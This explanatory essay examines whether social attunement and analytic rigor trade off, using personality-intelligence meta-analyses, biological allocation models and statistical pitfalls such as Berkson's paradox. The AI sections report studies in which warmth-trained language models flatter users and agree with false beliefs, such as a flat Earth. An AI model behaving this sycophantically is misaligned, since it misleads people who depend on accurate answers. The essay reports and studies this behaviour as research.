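# Do social attunement and analytic rigor trade off? Evidence from people, animals and AI

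## What is meant by social attunement, analytic rigor and a trade-off between them?

Social attunement is noticing, understanding and responding to what other minds think, feel and want. Analytic rigor is reasoning that follows evidence and logic to correct conclusions, even unwelcome ones. Many people suspect that the two trade off, so that more of one tends to mean less of the other. Popular fiction reflects this suspicion in stock characters such as the brilliant scientist who cannot tell what others are feeling and the charmer who will say anything. Psychologists, neuroscientists and animal behaviour researchers have all gathered evidence on the question, and AI researchers began to do so once many people were asking chatbots for advice.

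*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells a chatbot that they have been feeling down and think the Earth is flat, then asks whether it is. One version of the model replies that there may be a misunderstanding and that the Earth is a sphere. Another version, which the researchers had trained to sound warmer, offers sympathy and then agrees that the Earth is flat. Human advisers face similar situations, such as when a doctor's frightened patient is certain that a herbal remedy is shrinking a tumour, but the scan shows that it is growing.

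### Understanding, pleasing and agreeing

The doctor needs some skill at understanding what the patient believes about the remedy, what he fears and how much he has already guessed. Psychologists call this skill theory of mind or cognitive empathy, the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend. It differs from affective empathy, which means responding to another's feelings with a fitting feeling of one's own, and a doctor may have plenty of one and little of the other. Cognitive empathy can help a swindler, but it doesn't require distorting the truth. Working out why the patient trusts the remedy is itself an inference from evidence, so there is some reason to expect the skill to go along with rigor. A doctor who understands the fear also has a better chance of finding words for the bad news that the patient can take in.

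The wish to please is a motive, and someone can have it without any social skill. It can distort what the doctor says more directly than what she thinks. She may read the scan correctly and then soften her account of it. *I Like the Food You Made!* found in experiments that people were less likely to tell the blunt truth to someone who did not know how to handle failure. Caring about a person need not lead to lying, though. *Testing Causal Effects of Empathy on Children's Prosociality in Politeness Dilemmas* found that more empathic children gave more encouragement in an art-rating task, but their empathy did not predict whether they told polite lies.

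Pressure to agree comes from other people. Suppose the patient's whole family is in the room and they all swear by the remedy. Conformity means changing one's judgement or behaviour to match that of others, and a doctor with no particular wish to please may still conform because she fears a complaint or takes the family's shared confidence as evidence that the remedy works. Sometimes it is evidence, which makes this case harder to judge than the others. A rigorous thinker should move towards other people's opinions roughly in proportion to how much those people know.

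In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The term describes the behaviour, whatever its cause. A model might flatter because training rewarded pleasing replies, or give way because the user sounds sure; the UK AI Security Institute has found that a user's professed certainty affects how sycophantic the reply is. Evidence that pleasing or agreeing with people reduces accuracy therefore does little to show whether minds that understand others well reason badly.

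### Three senses of "trade-off"

In its loosest sense, "trade-off" means that in some population of people, animals or models, those with more of one trait tend to have less of the other. An example is the claim that a firm's best auditors have the worst social skills. Checking it would require measuring both traits in a large, unbiased sample of auditors, and preferably also of people who never became auditors. Even a negative correlation would leave the cause open. *The Rate-Size Trade-Off Structures Intraspecific Variation in Daphnia ambigua Life History Parameters* describes such a case in oaks, where growth and reproduction can be negatively correlated because the climate affects both.

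In a shared-resource trade-off, two abilities draw on the same limited resource, so more of one leaves less of the resource for the other. A law student with ten free hours a week who spends eight on practice exams has two left for friends, and may learn less about people as a result. Garland, Downs and Ives, biologists who distinguish six common causes of trade-offs, call this an allocation constraint and give energy, time, space and essential nutrients as examples of the resource. In a brain, the resource could be tissue or time. In an artificial neural network, it could be training or parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does. The most telling experiment would hold the total amount of the resource fixed, shift some of it from one ability to the other, and check whether the first ability gets worse. It would then increase the total. If the loss disappears,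 the trade-off was real but matters little for a mind with spare capacity.

A conflict of aims arises when a single act cannot serve both goals. The everyday example is a friend's terrible poem, and Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, turned it into mathematics. Their simplest speaker chooses the remark w with the highest utility, or at least tends to:

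U = φ · ln P(s | w) + (1 − φ) · V(w) − C(w)

Here s is the true quality of the poem, from zero to three hearts. P(s | w) is the probability that a listener who hears w will infer s. V(w) is how good the listener will think the poem is, on average, and C(w) is a small penalty for using more words. The weight φ runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about kindness, to 1, for one who cares only about informing. If the poem deserves three hearts, "amazing" is both informative and kind, so the speaker faces no trade-off. If it deserves none, "terrible" is the most informative remark and "amazing" the kindest. Whether the two goals conflict therefore depends on the poem, even when the speaker's abilities and φ stay the same.

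People often partly avoid the trade-off by being indirect. When Yoon and colleagues added a further goal to their model, appearing both honest and kind, its speaker came to prefer vaguer remarks such as "it wasn't amazing". Human participants who were trying to be both informative and kind also preferred such remarks about bad work. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, later fitted the model to the choices of AI systems. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted those choices in the expected direction, and by more than the same instructions shift people's choices. Shifts in response to instructions would be expected if the trade-off is a matter of priorities.

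Evidence of a trade-off would therefore be a loss of accuracy that appears when the truth is unwelcome and disappears when it is welcome. Greater intelligence does not remove this conflict, since even a brilliant doctor must still decide what to tell a patient. It may narrow the conflict, because a doctor can draw on the whole language to find wording that is both accurate and kind, while Yoon and colleagues gave their speakers only eight phrases.

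### Reading the statistics

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Researchers calculate it by squaring each score's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. IQ tests conventionally have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Researchers often state differences in standard deviations so that they can compare tests that use different scales.

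The correlation coefficient, r, describes how closely two measures follow a straight-line relationship. It is the average product of people's two scores, with each score expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below its mean. It ranges from −1 (a perfect inverse relationship) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect positive relationship). The square of r is the share of variance (the standard deviation squared) in one measure that can be predicted from the other.

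*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), a meta-analysis of 115 samples with 36,833 people, found a correlation of r = 0.30 between people's ratings of their own intelligence and their scores on standardised tests. Self-ratings therefore account for 9% of the variance in scores (0.30 squared). People who rate themselves one standard deviation above average will typically score 0.30 of a standard deviation above it, or four to five IQ points. A correlation of that size can matter a good deal for a theory, but it is nearly useless for judging one person. Anyone who guessed strangers' IQs from their self-ratings would have a typical error of a little over 14 points, compared with 15 for guessing 100 every time.

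### Measuring people

Self-report questionnaires are the cheapest instrument and probably the most common. Personality researchers mostly use them to measure the Big Five, the broad traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeableness covers compassion, politeness, trust and cooperation, so it is much closer to the wish to please than to skill at understanding others.

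Ability tests have right answers. *Empathic accuracy in individuals at ultra-high risk for psychosis* used an instrument of each type, and the contrast is instructive. Its questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, presents 28 statements about empathy, and respondents rate from 0 to 4 how well each one describes them. In its ability test, participants watched videos of people telling a personal story and turned a dial to show how positive or negative the storyteller's emotions were. Their score was the correlation between their ratings and the storyteller's own. (Even this test rests on self-report at one remove, since the storyteller supplies the right answers.)

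Empathy questionnaires cannot stand in for tests of empathic ability. Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants and found that self-rated cognitive empathy accounted for only about 1% of the variance in performance on the corresponding tasks (an r of roughly 0.1, well below the figure for intelligence). Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition*, suspected that earlier work had hidden a link by combining different kinds of empathy and different kinds of task. They separated the habit of taking other people's perspective from the habit of catching their emotions, and simple tasks such as recognising an expression from harder ones such as inferring a thought, but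 still found little association among 2,376 people.

One explanation is that people are poor judges of their own empathy. Another, raised in *Measures of empathy and compassion*, a review of the available instruments, is that the questionnaires and the tasks may capture different things. Both are probably partly true, since a person can try hard and often to see the other side and still be bad at it. Either way, questionnaires record how people see themselves, so a study that correlates an empathy questionnaire with an IQ test does not show whether people who understand others well also reason well.

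Researchers can also ask people to do something, such as write a letter to a prisoner convicted of a violent crime or divide money in a game, and score how generous they are. These tasks avoid flattering self-descriptions, but the same review warns that how they relate to behaviour outside the laboratory is unknown. The scores also mix skill with motive, because someone who understood the prisoner perfectly may still write a cold letter.

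Analytic rigor is easier to test, up to a point, because intelligence tests and reasoning problems have right answers. But people usually work on them in a quiet room where nobody minds what the answer is. These tests can show whether a person is able to reach a correct conclusion, but it takes a different experiment to show whether they will stick to it in front of an upset friend or a hostile committee.

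### Language models and their tests

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the network adjusts its parameters to predict a very large body of text, mostly written by people, and learns facts, patterns of argument and social manners. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to change the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples show the kind of reply the developers want. Ibrahim and colleagues used this method to raise their models' warmth, the degree to which outputs signal friendliness, trustworthiness and good intent.

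In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The source of the score strongly affects which kinds those are. A program that checks solutions to mathematical problems rewards correct answers, while reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the answers people prefer, which may be agreeable ones. In an earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) list reinforcement learning from human feedback as a common method for adapting a pretrained model, along with supervised fine-tuning and Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written set of principles.

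Developers compare models on benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together represent some phenomenon. GSM8K, for instance, represents multi-step mathematical reasoning with school word problems and counts exact matches with the correct answer. Some theory-of-mind benchmarks have models read fictional conversations and answer questions about what each participant believes. Of the 445 benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the score reflects the intended phenomenon. They also note that most tasks draw on general abilities such as following instructions. A model that reads carefully will score higher on both the word problems and the fictional conversations, so the format alone should produce some positive correlation between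 social and analytic benchmarks.

Researchers also give models personality questionnaires, but the results are even less trustworthy than in people. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared how 12 models described themselves with how they behaved. To measure sycophancy, they asked for a verdict on a moral dilemma, asked again after stating a contrary user opinion, and recorded whether the verdict changed. Telling a model to adopt an agreeable persona strongly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy. Across all traits and tasks, about 24% of the associations between self-description and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction human studies would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. These models are now a generation or more old, and the largest Qwen model did noticeably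 better than chance, so the gap between self-description and behaviour may be closing. For now, a model's description of its own character is poor evidence of how it will treat a user who is sad and mistaken.

People now take everyday problems to AI systems, and developers are making these systems both more capable and more personable. Some observers hope that very capable minds will also be considerate. Others expect rigor without social feeling, or charm without accuracy. Each of these expectations depends on a belief about how social attunement and analytic rigor are related in existing minds.

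## When does a correlation show a trade-off, and when does it hide one?

If two abilities draw on a shared resource, we would expect them to be negatively correlated, so that those who know most about people know least about mathematics. Evolutionary biologists expected a similar pattern in animals. An animal that puts more food into its eggs has less left to keep itself alive, so the most fertile individuals should die soonest, but often they don't. In 1986 the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong published a model that explains why, and it applies to minds with little change.

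### The allocation model

Suppose that each mind has total resources R, which might be hours of practice. It spends a share b on social skill (S) and the rest on analytic skill (A):

S = bR and A = (1 − b)R

Here S is skill at understanding others and does not include the wish to please. Since S and analytic skill (A) add up to R, a person with a fixed R loses one point of A for every point of S gained, and this rate is the same for everyone.

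Now let R and b differ from person to person, independently of each other, with averages m and k. The covariance of S and A is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it always has the same sign as the correlation. The product SA equals b(1 − b)R². Because b and R are independent, its average is the average of b(1 − b) times the average of R². The average of any squared quantity is its squared average plus its variance, so R² averages m² + Var(R), and b(1 − b) averages k(1 − k) − Var(b). Multiplying these and subtracting the product of the averages, which is k(1 − k)m², leaves

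Cov(S, A) = Var(R) · k(1 − k) − Var(b) · [m² + Var(R)]

The first term comes from differences in people's total resources, because people with more resources have more of both skills. The second comes from differences in how people divide their resources between the two skills. The sign of the correlation depends on which term is larger.

In this example, the average split is even, m = 100, k = 0.5 and b has a standard deviation of 0.1, so most people spend between 40% and 60% of their resources on social skill. Because the average split is even, S and A have the same variance, which is the sum of the two terms. Their correlation is the covariance divided by that variance.

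| SD of R | First term | Second term | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 101 | −76 | −0.60 |
| 20 | 100 | 104 | −4 | −0.02 |
| 30 | 225 | 109 | +116 | +0.35 |

A researcher who sampled the population in the top row would report a strong trade-off, and one who sampled the bottom row would report that social and analytic skill go together, even though each individual faces the same choice in every row. The correlation crosses zero roughly where resources and shares vary by the same proportion, here about 20% of their averages. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* states more generally that the model yields a negative correlation only when allocation (the shares) varies more than acquisition (the resources).

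The usual example is houses and cars. On a given income, spending more on a house leaves less for a car. But Zuk, Bryant and colleagues point out in *Trade-offs in Parasitology, Evolution and Behavior* that people with expensive cars tend to have expensive houses, because some people have far more money than others. Language models differ enormously in size and training, so they probably belong near the bottom of the table. This matters for interpreting the general factor in AI benchmarks.

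Not every positive correlation hides a trade-off. Any two positive scores fit the model after the fact. Someone with 60 points of social skill and 40 of analytic skill has, by definition, a total (R) of 100 and a social share (b) of 0.6, whether or not the two skills ever competed for anything. To test the idea, researchers must measure R separately, for instance in hours or parameters. Otherwise they can use the model to explain away any failed prediction. *Earlier sexual debut predicts higher (not lower) levels of father care* found the reverse of an expected trade-off and suggested, as one possibility, that the fathers it studied were too well off to face it. That may be right, but a correlation alone cannot show whether ample resources hid a trade-off or none existed.

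Reznick, Nunney and Tessier (2000), in *Big houses, big cars, superfleas and the costs of reproduction*, warned biologists that because early theorists needed reproduction to have a cost, it was easy to assume that it did. They considered the "superfleas" of their title, from work by Ken Spitze, the strongest empirical challenge to the idea that such costs are universal.

### Selection can create a negative correlation

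The opposite error is to see a trade-off where there is none. Suppose social and analytic skill are independent among a university's applicants and follow the same bell curve. If the university admits the 10% with the highest combined scores, the correlation between the two skills among admitted students is about −0.71, although no student gave up any of one skill to get more of the other.

A student with weak social skills can only get in with outstanding analytic ones, and vice versa, so the two skills are negatively correlated among admitted students. Suppose the skills are independent among applicants and follow bell curves with the same spread. Their sum and difference are then also independent, so admitting only the students with the highest sums reduces the variance of the sums to about 17% of its original value but leaves the variance of the differences unchanged. The correlation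 between the skills equals the variance of the sums minus that of the differences, divided by the total of the two. With the original variances set to 1, this is (1 − 1)/(1 + 1), or zero, among applicants and (0.17 − 1)/(0.17 + 1), or −0.71, among admitted students.

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, or collider bias. A collider is a common effect of two causes, as admission is in this example. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) credits the paradox to Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic who identified it in the 1940s, but notes that the geneticist Sewall Wright had found it earlier, in 1921.

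This distortion can reverse a real correlation. If the two skills had a correlation of +0.30 among applicants, it would be about −0.52 among admitted students. The correlation among applicants would have to be +0.71 for the correlation among students to be zero. The distortion is smaller when admission also depends on other things. If luck and other qualities accounted for half the variance in the admission score, skills that were independent among applicants would have a correlation of about −0.26 among students. Lenient selection also reduces the distortion, but rejecting only the bottom 5% of applicants would still produce a correlation of about −0.11.

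Height helps in basketball, but Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022), in *A ’compensatory selection’ effect with standardized tests*, found no significant correlation between height and points scored among 540 players in the National Basketball Association. Nor did they find one between height and a broader measure of each player's contribution, even though heights ranged widely, from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches. Short men reach the league only if they are exceptional in other ways, and those other qualities cancel the advantage of height among the players selected.

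Many people form their impressions of clever colleagues in universities, laboratories and technology firms, which often select in this way. A laboratory may hire an abrasive applicant who has solved a hard problem and a middling analyst who can hold a team together. It turns away people who are poor at both, so its staff seldom meet them. People who excel at both may have gone somewhere more prestigious, which makes the negative correlation stronger. If a firm's recruits all fell between the top 10% and the top 5% on the summed score, the correlation among them would be about −0.98. No real firm measures applicants so precisely, but the correlation would still be negative. Someone who has spent a career in such places may therefore be wrong about people in general, even if they describe their colleagues accurately.

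This account applies only where both skills help people get in. If a mathematics department chose its members purely on their proofs, that selection would not create a negative correlation between independent skills, so a strong one there would need another explanation.

Some studies have found that more intelligent people are less conscientious, meaning less organised and persistent, and one theory is that less intelligent people work harder to compensate. *Intelligence, Personality and Tolerance of Ambiguity* describes how researchers challenged these findings by showing that selected samples can make a correlation look negative when it is zero or positive in the whole population. *Predicting School Grades* reports that most studies find no significant correlation, and that a recent meta-analysis found none overall but did find negative correlations for some narrower aspects of conscientiousness.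 Selection may therefore explain much, but not all, of the apparent trade-off.

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed data on 34,839 adults at the top of their fields, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and chess players. Among young and less elite performers, early success generally predicts later success. Among the very best adults, early success was negatively related to later success, and those who reached the highest level had practised their own discipline less than those just below it. Güllich and colleagues conclude that the field needs new explanations of how people become world-class. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* argues, using simulations and long-term records from chess and athletics, that selecting only top performers can by itself produce such reversals. This doesn't prove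 that the reversals are artefacts, and to find out, researchers would also need to follow people who never reached the top.

### How measurement can mislead

Even an unselected sample can mislead if the measures are poor. Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, and others like to present themselves well. Either habit raises scores for both empathy and self-rated logical ability. If one of these habits accounts for 20% of the variance in each score, two unrelated traits will show a correlation of +0.20, and a true negative correlation may disappear. Questionnaire designers can reduce the first problem by wording half the items in reverse, so that the habit of agreeing no longer pushes every item's score in the same direction. Self-flattery is harder to remove, and ability tests with right answers are a better remedy for it.

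Difference scores err in the other direction, by showing a trade-off where there may be none. A researcher might subtract each person's analytic score from their social score and call the result "orientation towards people". If the two skills are independent and equally spread out, the new score will correlate at −0.71 with analytic skill, simply because analytic skill was subtracted to get it. Forced-choice tests are worse. If a test repeatedly asks whether someone would rather comfort a friend or mend a clock, and each answer gives a point to one scale or the other, the correlation between the scales must be −1. Such a test cannot detect a person who loves doing both. When a study contrasts "people who are good with systems" with "people who are good with people", readers can check whether its measure allowed anyone to score high on both.

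Sex differences can also create a correlation when researchers pool men and women. If the two skills are unrelated within each sex, but women average higher on a social measure and men on an analytic one, the measures will correlate negatively in a mixed sample. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which, as *Taming Entanglement* puts it, an association "emerges, disappears or reverses" when one divides the population into subpopulations. With equal numbers of men and women and a gap of half a standard deviation on each measure, the pooled correlation is only about −0.06. A gap of a full standard deviation on each gives −0.20. Group differences can therefore explain a weak negative correlation but hardly a strong one, and researchers can check for this by calculating the correlation within each sex.

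Restricted range resembles Berkson's paradox, but it weakens a correlation without changing its sign. If a study recruits only people in the top 10% for analytic skill, their analytic scores vary little, and a correlation of +0.30 in the population shrinks to about +0.13. Selection on the sum of both skills turned the same +0.30 into −0.52. Researchers often check for a wide spread of scores to rule out restricted range, but Huber and colleagues stress that this check offers no protection against selection on several qualities at once. There is a standard correction for restricted range, but they know of none for Berkson's paradox.

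### Designs that reveal a trade-off directly

The best evidence comes from changing one ability and seeing what happens to the other. Edward and Chapman (2011) describe experiments in which biologists randomly assign animals to groups in similar environments, change how much each group reproduces, and measure later survival and fertility. Random assignment spreads animals with more and fewer resources evenly across the groups. Zuk and colleagues discuss an experiment in which biologists moved newly hatched great tits between nests. Fathers with enlarged broods brought more food, and more than twice as many of them had malaria as other fathers. Earlier observations had often suggested the opposite, because heavily parasitised animals tend to reproduce less.

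Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*, compared 20 observational and 58 experimental effects across many bird species. Birds that naturally laid more eggs survived better, but birds survived worse when experimenters gave them extra young, so natural variation alone would have given the wrong sign for the effect of raising more young. With clutch size expressed as a proportional increase, the effects on the log odds of survival were +0.39 in the observational data and −0.27 in the experiments.

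Winder and colleagues, however, found the clearest harm to parents in species that normally lay few eggs, where one more chick is a large extra burden. They concluded that the trade-off appears mainly when experimenters push parents beyond their natural limits. The trade-off does little to explain why some birds in a population lay more eggs than others. An experiment on people could mislead in the same way. If medical students had to spend every waking hour practising bedside manner, their pharmacology would surely suffer, but that would be little evidence that doctors with good bedside manner know less pharmacology.

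Richardson and Smiseth (2018), in *Effects of variation in resource acquisition during different stages*, studied burying beetles, which raise their larvae on the carcass of a small animal. The carcass is the larvae's only food, so the experimenters could control the food supply by weighing it. They gave 187 females either a small mouse carcass (3–8 grams) or a large one (23–28 grams). When they ignored differences in resources, they found no relationship between the number of larvae and their average size. On small carcasses, mothers with more larvae had smaller ones. On large carcasses, they found no such trade-off, and 90 of the 106 broods left before finishing the food.

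The beetles show why it is useful to fix the total and then raise it. A study that used only small carcasses would have found a trade-off and might have concluded that it always occurs in these beetles, while a study that used only large ones would have missed it. In people, researchers can fix practice time but not talent or brain tissue. Neural networks suit this design much better, because an experimenter can give two networks the same number of parameters and amount of training and vary only the mixture of social and analytic examples.

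Researchers can also follow the same individuals over time. This removes lasting differences such as talent or schooling, but temporary ones remain. *The behaviour–performance continuum* describes an imaginary population of giant squid in which the best at sinking ships are the slowest swimmers, because a broader body is stronger but slower. When any one squid trains, however, it gets better at both. The correlation within individuals is therefore mostly positive, even though body shape imposes a trade-off. Similarly, a person may be both more perceptive and more logical after a good night's sleep, so within-person studies should hold sleep, effort and practice steady, or at least record them.

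Within-person tests work best for detecting a conflict of aims. Suppose the same doctor reports welcome and unwelcome results from equally clear scans, in random order. If the doctor is less accurate only when the results are unwelcome, neither a lack of skill nor fatigue can explain the difference.

Correlations across individuals rank below all of these. The most useful come from broad, unselected samples, with ability tests for both skills and a separate measure of resources. Correlations from a single profession, or from scales that force a choice between the skills, are the weakest evidence of a trade-off, but they can still be good for prediction. A firm that wants to know whether its next brilliant analyst is likely to be tactless should look at the analysts it hires, whether the pattern comes from human nature or from its own recruitment.

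## Are agreeable people worse at reasoning?

On average, agreeable people do no worse than others on intelligence tests, according to many studies over about a century that gave the same people both personality questionnaires and intelligence tests. We would expect them to do worse if the wish to please made people reason badly, because agreeableness is the Big Five trait closest to that wish.

*Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) found almost no correlation (−0.01) between agreeableness and general mental ability, the general factor behind scores on many different tests. The estimate combines 375 samples with a total of 329,621 people. It is one of 3,543 meta-analyses that the psychologists Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones ran for the largest synthesis on the subject, *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability* (2023). That synthesis draws on over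 1,300 studies of more than 2 million people in 50 countries, according to the University of Minnesota's *New links found between personality and cognitive abilities*.

*Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) covered 272 samples with 162,636 people. Its inclusion criteria were stricter, allowing only four widely used families of personality questionnaire and only objective tests of intelligence. Agreeableness had a correlation of 0.00 with general intelligence across 196 of the samples, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.02. This estimate is very precise, and implies that people one standard deviation above average in agreeableness score somewhere between 0.3 IQ points lower and 0.6 points higher, on average, than people one standard deviation below. The two teams probably used many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it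 looks.

Women were about a third of a standard deviation more agreeable than men, and men scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on the tests, but controlling for sex raised the correlation between agreeableness and test scores by only about 0.02. Anglim and colleagues also found minimal evidence of curved relationships between personality and intelligence, such as one in which both very agreeable and very disagreeable people did badly. The results were similar for tests of reasoning in particular. For fluid ability, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, Anglim and colleagues found a correlation of +0.04 with agreeableness, and Stanek and Ones found −0.04.

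The correlation seems to vary between populations, typically by about 0.08 in either direction. A correlation of −0.15 found at one firm or university could therefore be real there without applying to everyone.

### Compassion and politeness

A total of zero can hide parts that point in different directions. Agreeableness has two main parts, compassion (caring about other people's feelings) and politeness (respecting their wishes and the rules of conduct). Suppose a researcher standardises the two scores and adds them up. If r<sub>C</sub> and r<sub>P</sub> are their correlations with intelligence, and r<sub>CP</sub> is their correlation with each other, the total's correlation with intelligence is

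r = (r<sub>C</sub> + r<sub>P</sub>) / √(2 + 2r<sub>CP</sub>)

If compassion had a correlation of +0.20 with intelligence and politeness had one of −0.20, overall agreeableness would have a correlation of zero. Yet people with the same overall agreeableness could still differ a good deal in expected intelligence. The correlation between compassion and politeness is about 0.45, so a kind but rude person (one standard deviation above average in compassion and one below in politeness) would have an expected IQ about 22 points higher than a courteous but cold person with the reverse scores.

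In *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones report that compassion and politeness have opposite patterns of correlation with cognitive abilities, and suggest that this may explain why the correlation for agreeableness as a whole is negligible. Compassion had a correlation of +0.26 with general mental ability, which is substantial by the usual standards of personality research. It would mean that compassionate people scored nearly eight IQ points higher than uncompassionate ones.

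But nearly all the data behind that figure come from Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students that began in 1960. It supplied all but 3,021 of the 357,568 people in the compassion analysis. When Stanek and Ones excluded it, in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023), the correlation between compassion and general mental ability was −0.01.

Including Project Talent, a large, representative survey, also raises the correlations between general mental ability and other attractive traits. The correlation with orderly habits rises from −0.03 to +0.17, and the correlation with energy and activity rises from +0.09 to +0.23. The survey may be right where many smaller studies are wrong, and the abler students may really have been kinder, tidier and livelier. They may also have been better at seeing which answers sounded good, or weaker readers may have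 answered more haphazardly.

Opposite effects of compassion and politeness cannot explain the zero correlation between agreeableness as a whole and general mental ability. The analysis of overall agreeableness has the same 375 samples and 329,621 people with or without Project Talent, so that survey's compassion scores were never included. Politeness would also need a correlation in the opposite direction from compassion's, but its correlation with general mental ability was 0.00.

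The table gives the results of Anglim and colleagues, with openness for comparison. The last column is the expected difference in IQ points between people one standard deviation above and one standard deviation below average on the trait.

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Share of variance | Difference in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness as a whole | 0.00 | 0% | 0 |
| Compassion | +0.10 | 1.0% | +3.0 |
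| Politeness | +0.03 | 0.1% | +0.9 |
| Trust | +0.04 | 0.2% | +1.2 |
| Altruism | −0.07 | 0.5% | −2.1 |
| Modesty | −0.08 | 0.6% | −2.4 |
| Openness | +0.17 | 2.9% | +5.1 |

With these figures, the kind but rude person would be expected to score about four IQ points higher than the courteous but cold one, instead of 22. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the compassion and politeness results come from only 3,044 people.

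The correlations are small and also depend on the questionnaire, which makes them a weak basis for a theory of the mind. Compassion and altruism both concern caring for others, but one has a positive correlation and the other a negative one. Modesty has a correlation of −0.08 in the NEO inventory and +0.01 in another questionnaire, the HEXACO, each based on more than 28,000 people. One possible reason is that very able people who describe their talents accurately score lower on modesty in some questionnaires.

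In *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones propose a shared-resource trade-off. They suggest that psychological energy is finite, so people who put more of it into intellectual pursuits have less left for being polite. Their best evidence is that politeness correlated at −0.12 with inductive reasoning (finding the rule behind a set of examples) and −0.16 with quantitative reasoning. These correlations would amount to differences of about four and five IQ points. But all 72,068 people in the quantitative analysis came from just three samples, so one or two very large datasets probably dominate it.

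Stanek and Ones did not measure energy either. They explain the positive results for compassion by suggesting that kindness earns social support, which makes up for the energy it uses. If kindness can both use energy and make up for it, the theory could fit almost any correlation. They also mention a simpler explanation for the politeness results, that able people may have less need of good manners to get what they want.

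### Achievement in science and at work

Agreeableness could hold back a scientist who reasons well, because much of a decades-long scientific career consists of choosing problems, defending results and competing for posts. An intelligence test, by contrast, takes about an hour and doesn't require the person taking it to persuade anyone.

Some evidence links low agreeableness to creativity, including in science. In *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity* (1998), the psychologist Gregory Feist combined about half a century of research and concluded that creative people tend to be more dominant, hostile and impulsive. Hostility was among the largest differences he found. A later review by Roberts, Feist and colleagues, *Finding and Developing the 21st Century Scientific Pioneer* (2024), also describes creative scientists as low in agreeableness, as well as open,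 dominant, ambitious and intelligent.

However, Feist's comparison of more and less creative scientists does not fit the stereotype of the brilliant but rude scientist very well. According to a summary of Feist's results, the more creative scientists scored 0.53 of a standard deviation higher on dominance, but also 0.77 higher on tolerance and 0.50 higher on psychological mindedness, a scale meant to capture interest in other people's needs, motives and experiences. A difference of 0.50 means that about 69% of the more creative scientists scored above the average of the less creative ones. Questionnaire scores don't prove skill at understanding people, but these suggest that a scientist can care little about pleasing others and still take a close interest in what motivates them.

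If agreeableness is unrelated to intelligence but disagreeable scientists achieve more, something other than general ability must explain the difference. Disagreeable scientists may be more willing to attack an accepted theory or insist on credit for their work. They may also have more time for research, since a chemist who refuses to sit on committees or read colleagues' drafts could gain several hours a week. That would be a shared-resource trade-off in which the resource is time, and an agreeable chemist who learned to say no would avoid it.

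Success could also make people less agreeable. A famous professor may face few consequences for being rude, and someone who has spent twenty years defending an unpopular theory may grow combative. To separate cause from effect, researchers need to measure personality before the achievement. Feist and Frank Barron did this by following men from graduate school to the age of 72. Tolerance and psychological mindedness in youth helped to predict lifetime creativity, even after they controlled for early ratings of intellect and potential. Later success cannot have caused those early scores, although a third factor, such as a good upbringing, might have contributed to both.

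Career selection also complicates the matter, since laboratories may tolerate difficult people only when they are brilliant. Agreeable people may also choose different subjects. *Of Anchors & Sails* reports correlations between agreeableness and knowledge of −0.15 for mathematics and −0.19 for general science, but +0.21 for the life sciences. A general weakness in reasoning would very likely affect knowledge of biology too. Differences in interests could produce this pattern, since people learn most about what they choose to study. However, the life sciences figure comes from only five samples.

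The findings about creative scientists may also be out of date. Roberts and colleagues note that the scientists in these studies mostly worked in the twentieth century, and call for tests in populations other than older white men. The NOMIS Foundation, describing a project on pioneering scientists, notes that much of today's science is done by large teams and depends heavily on outside funding. Leaders of such teams have to recruit and keep people, so hostility probably hurts them more than it hurt a theorist working alone.

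In life more generally, agreeableness looks like an advantage. *Agreeableness and Its Consequences* (Wilmot and Ones, 2022) combined 142 meta-analyses, covering 275 variables and more than 1.9 million people. Agreeableness had a desirable relationship with 93% of the variables, but the average correlation was only 0.16, which explains under 3% of the variance. At that correlation, about 55% of people with above-average agreeableness would also be above average on a typical outcome, compared with 45% of the rest.

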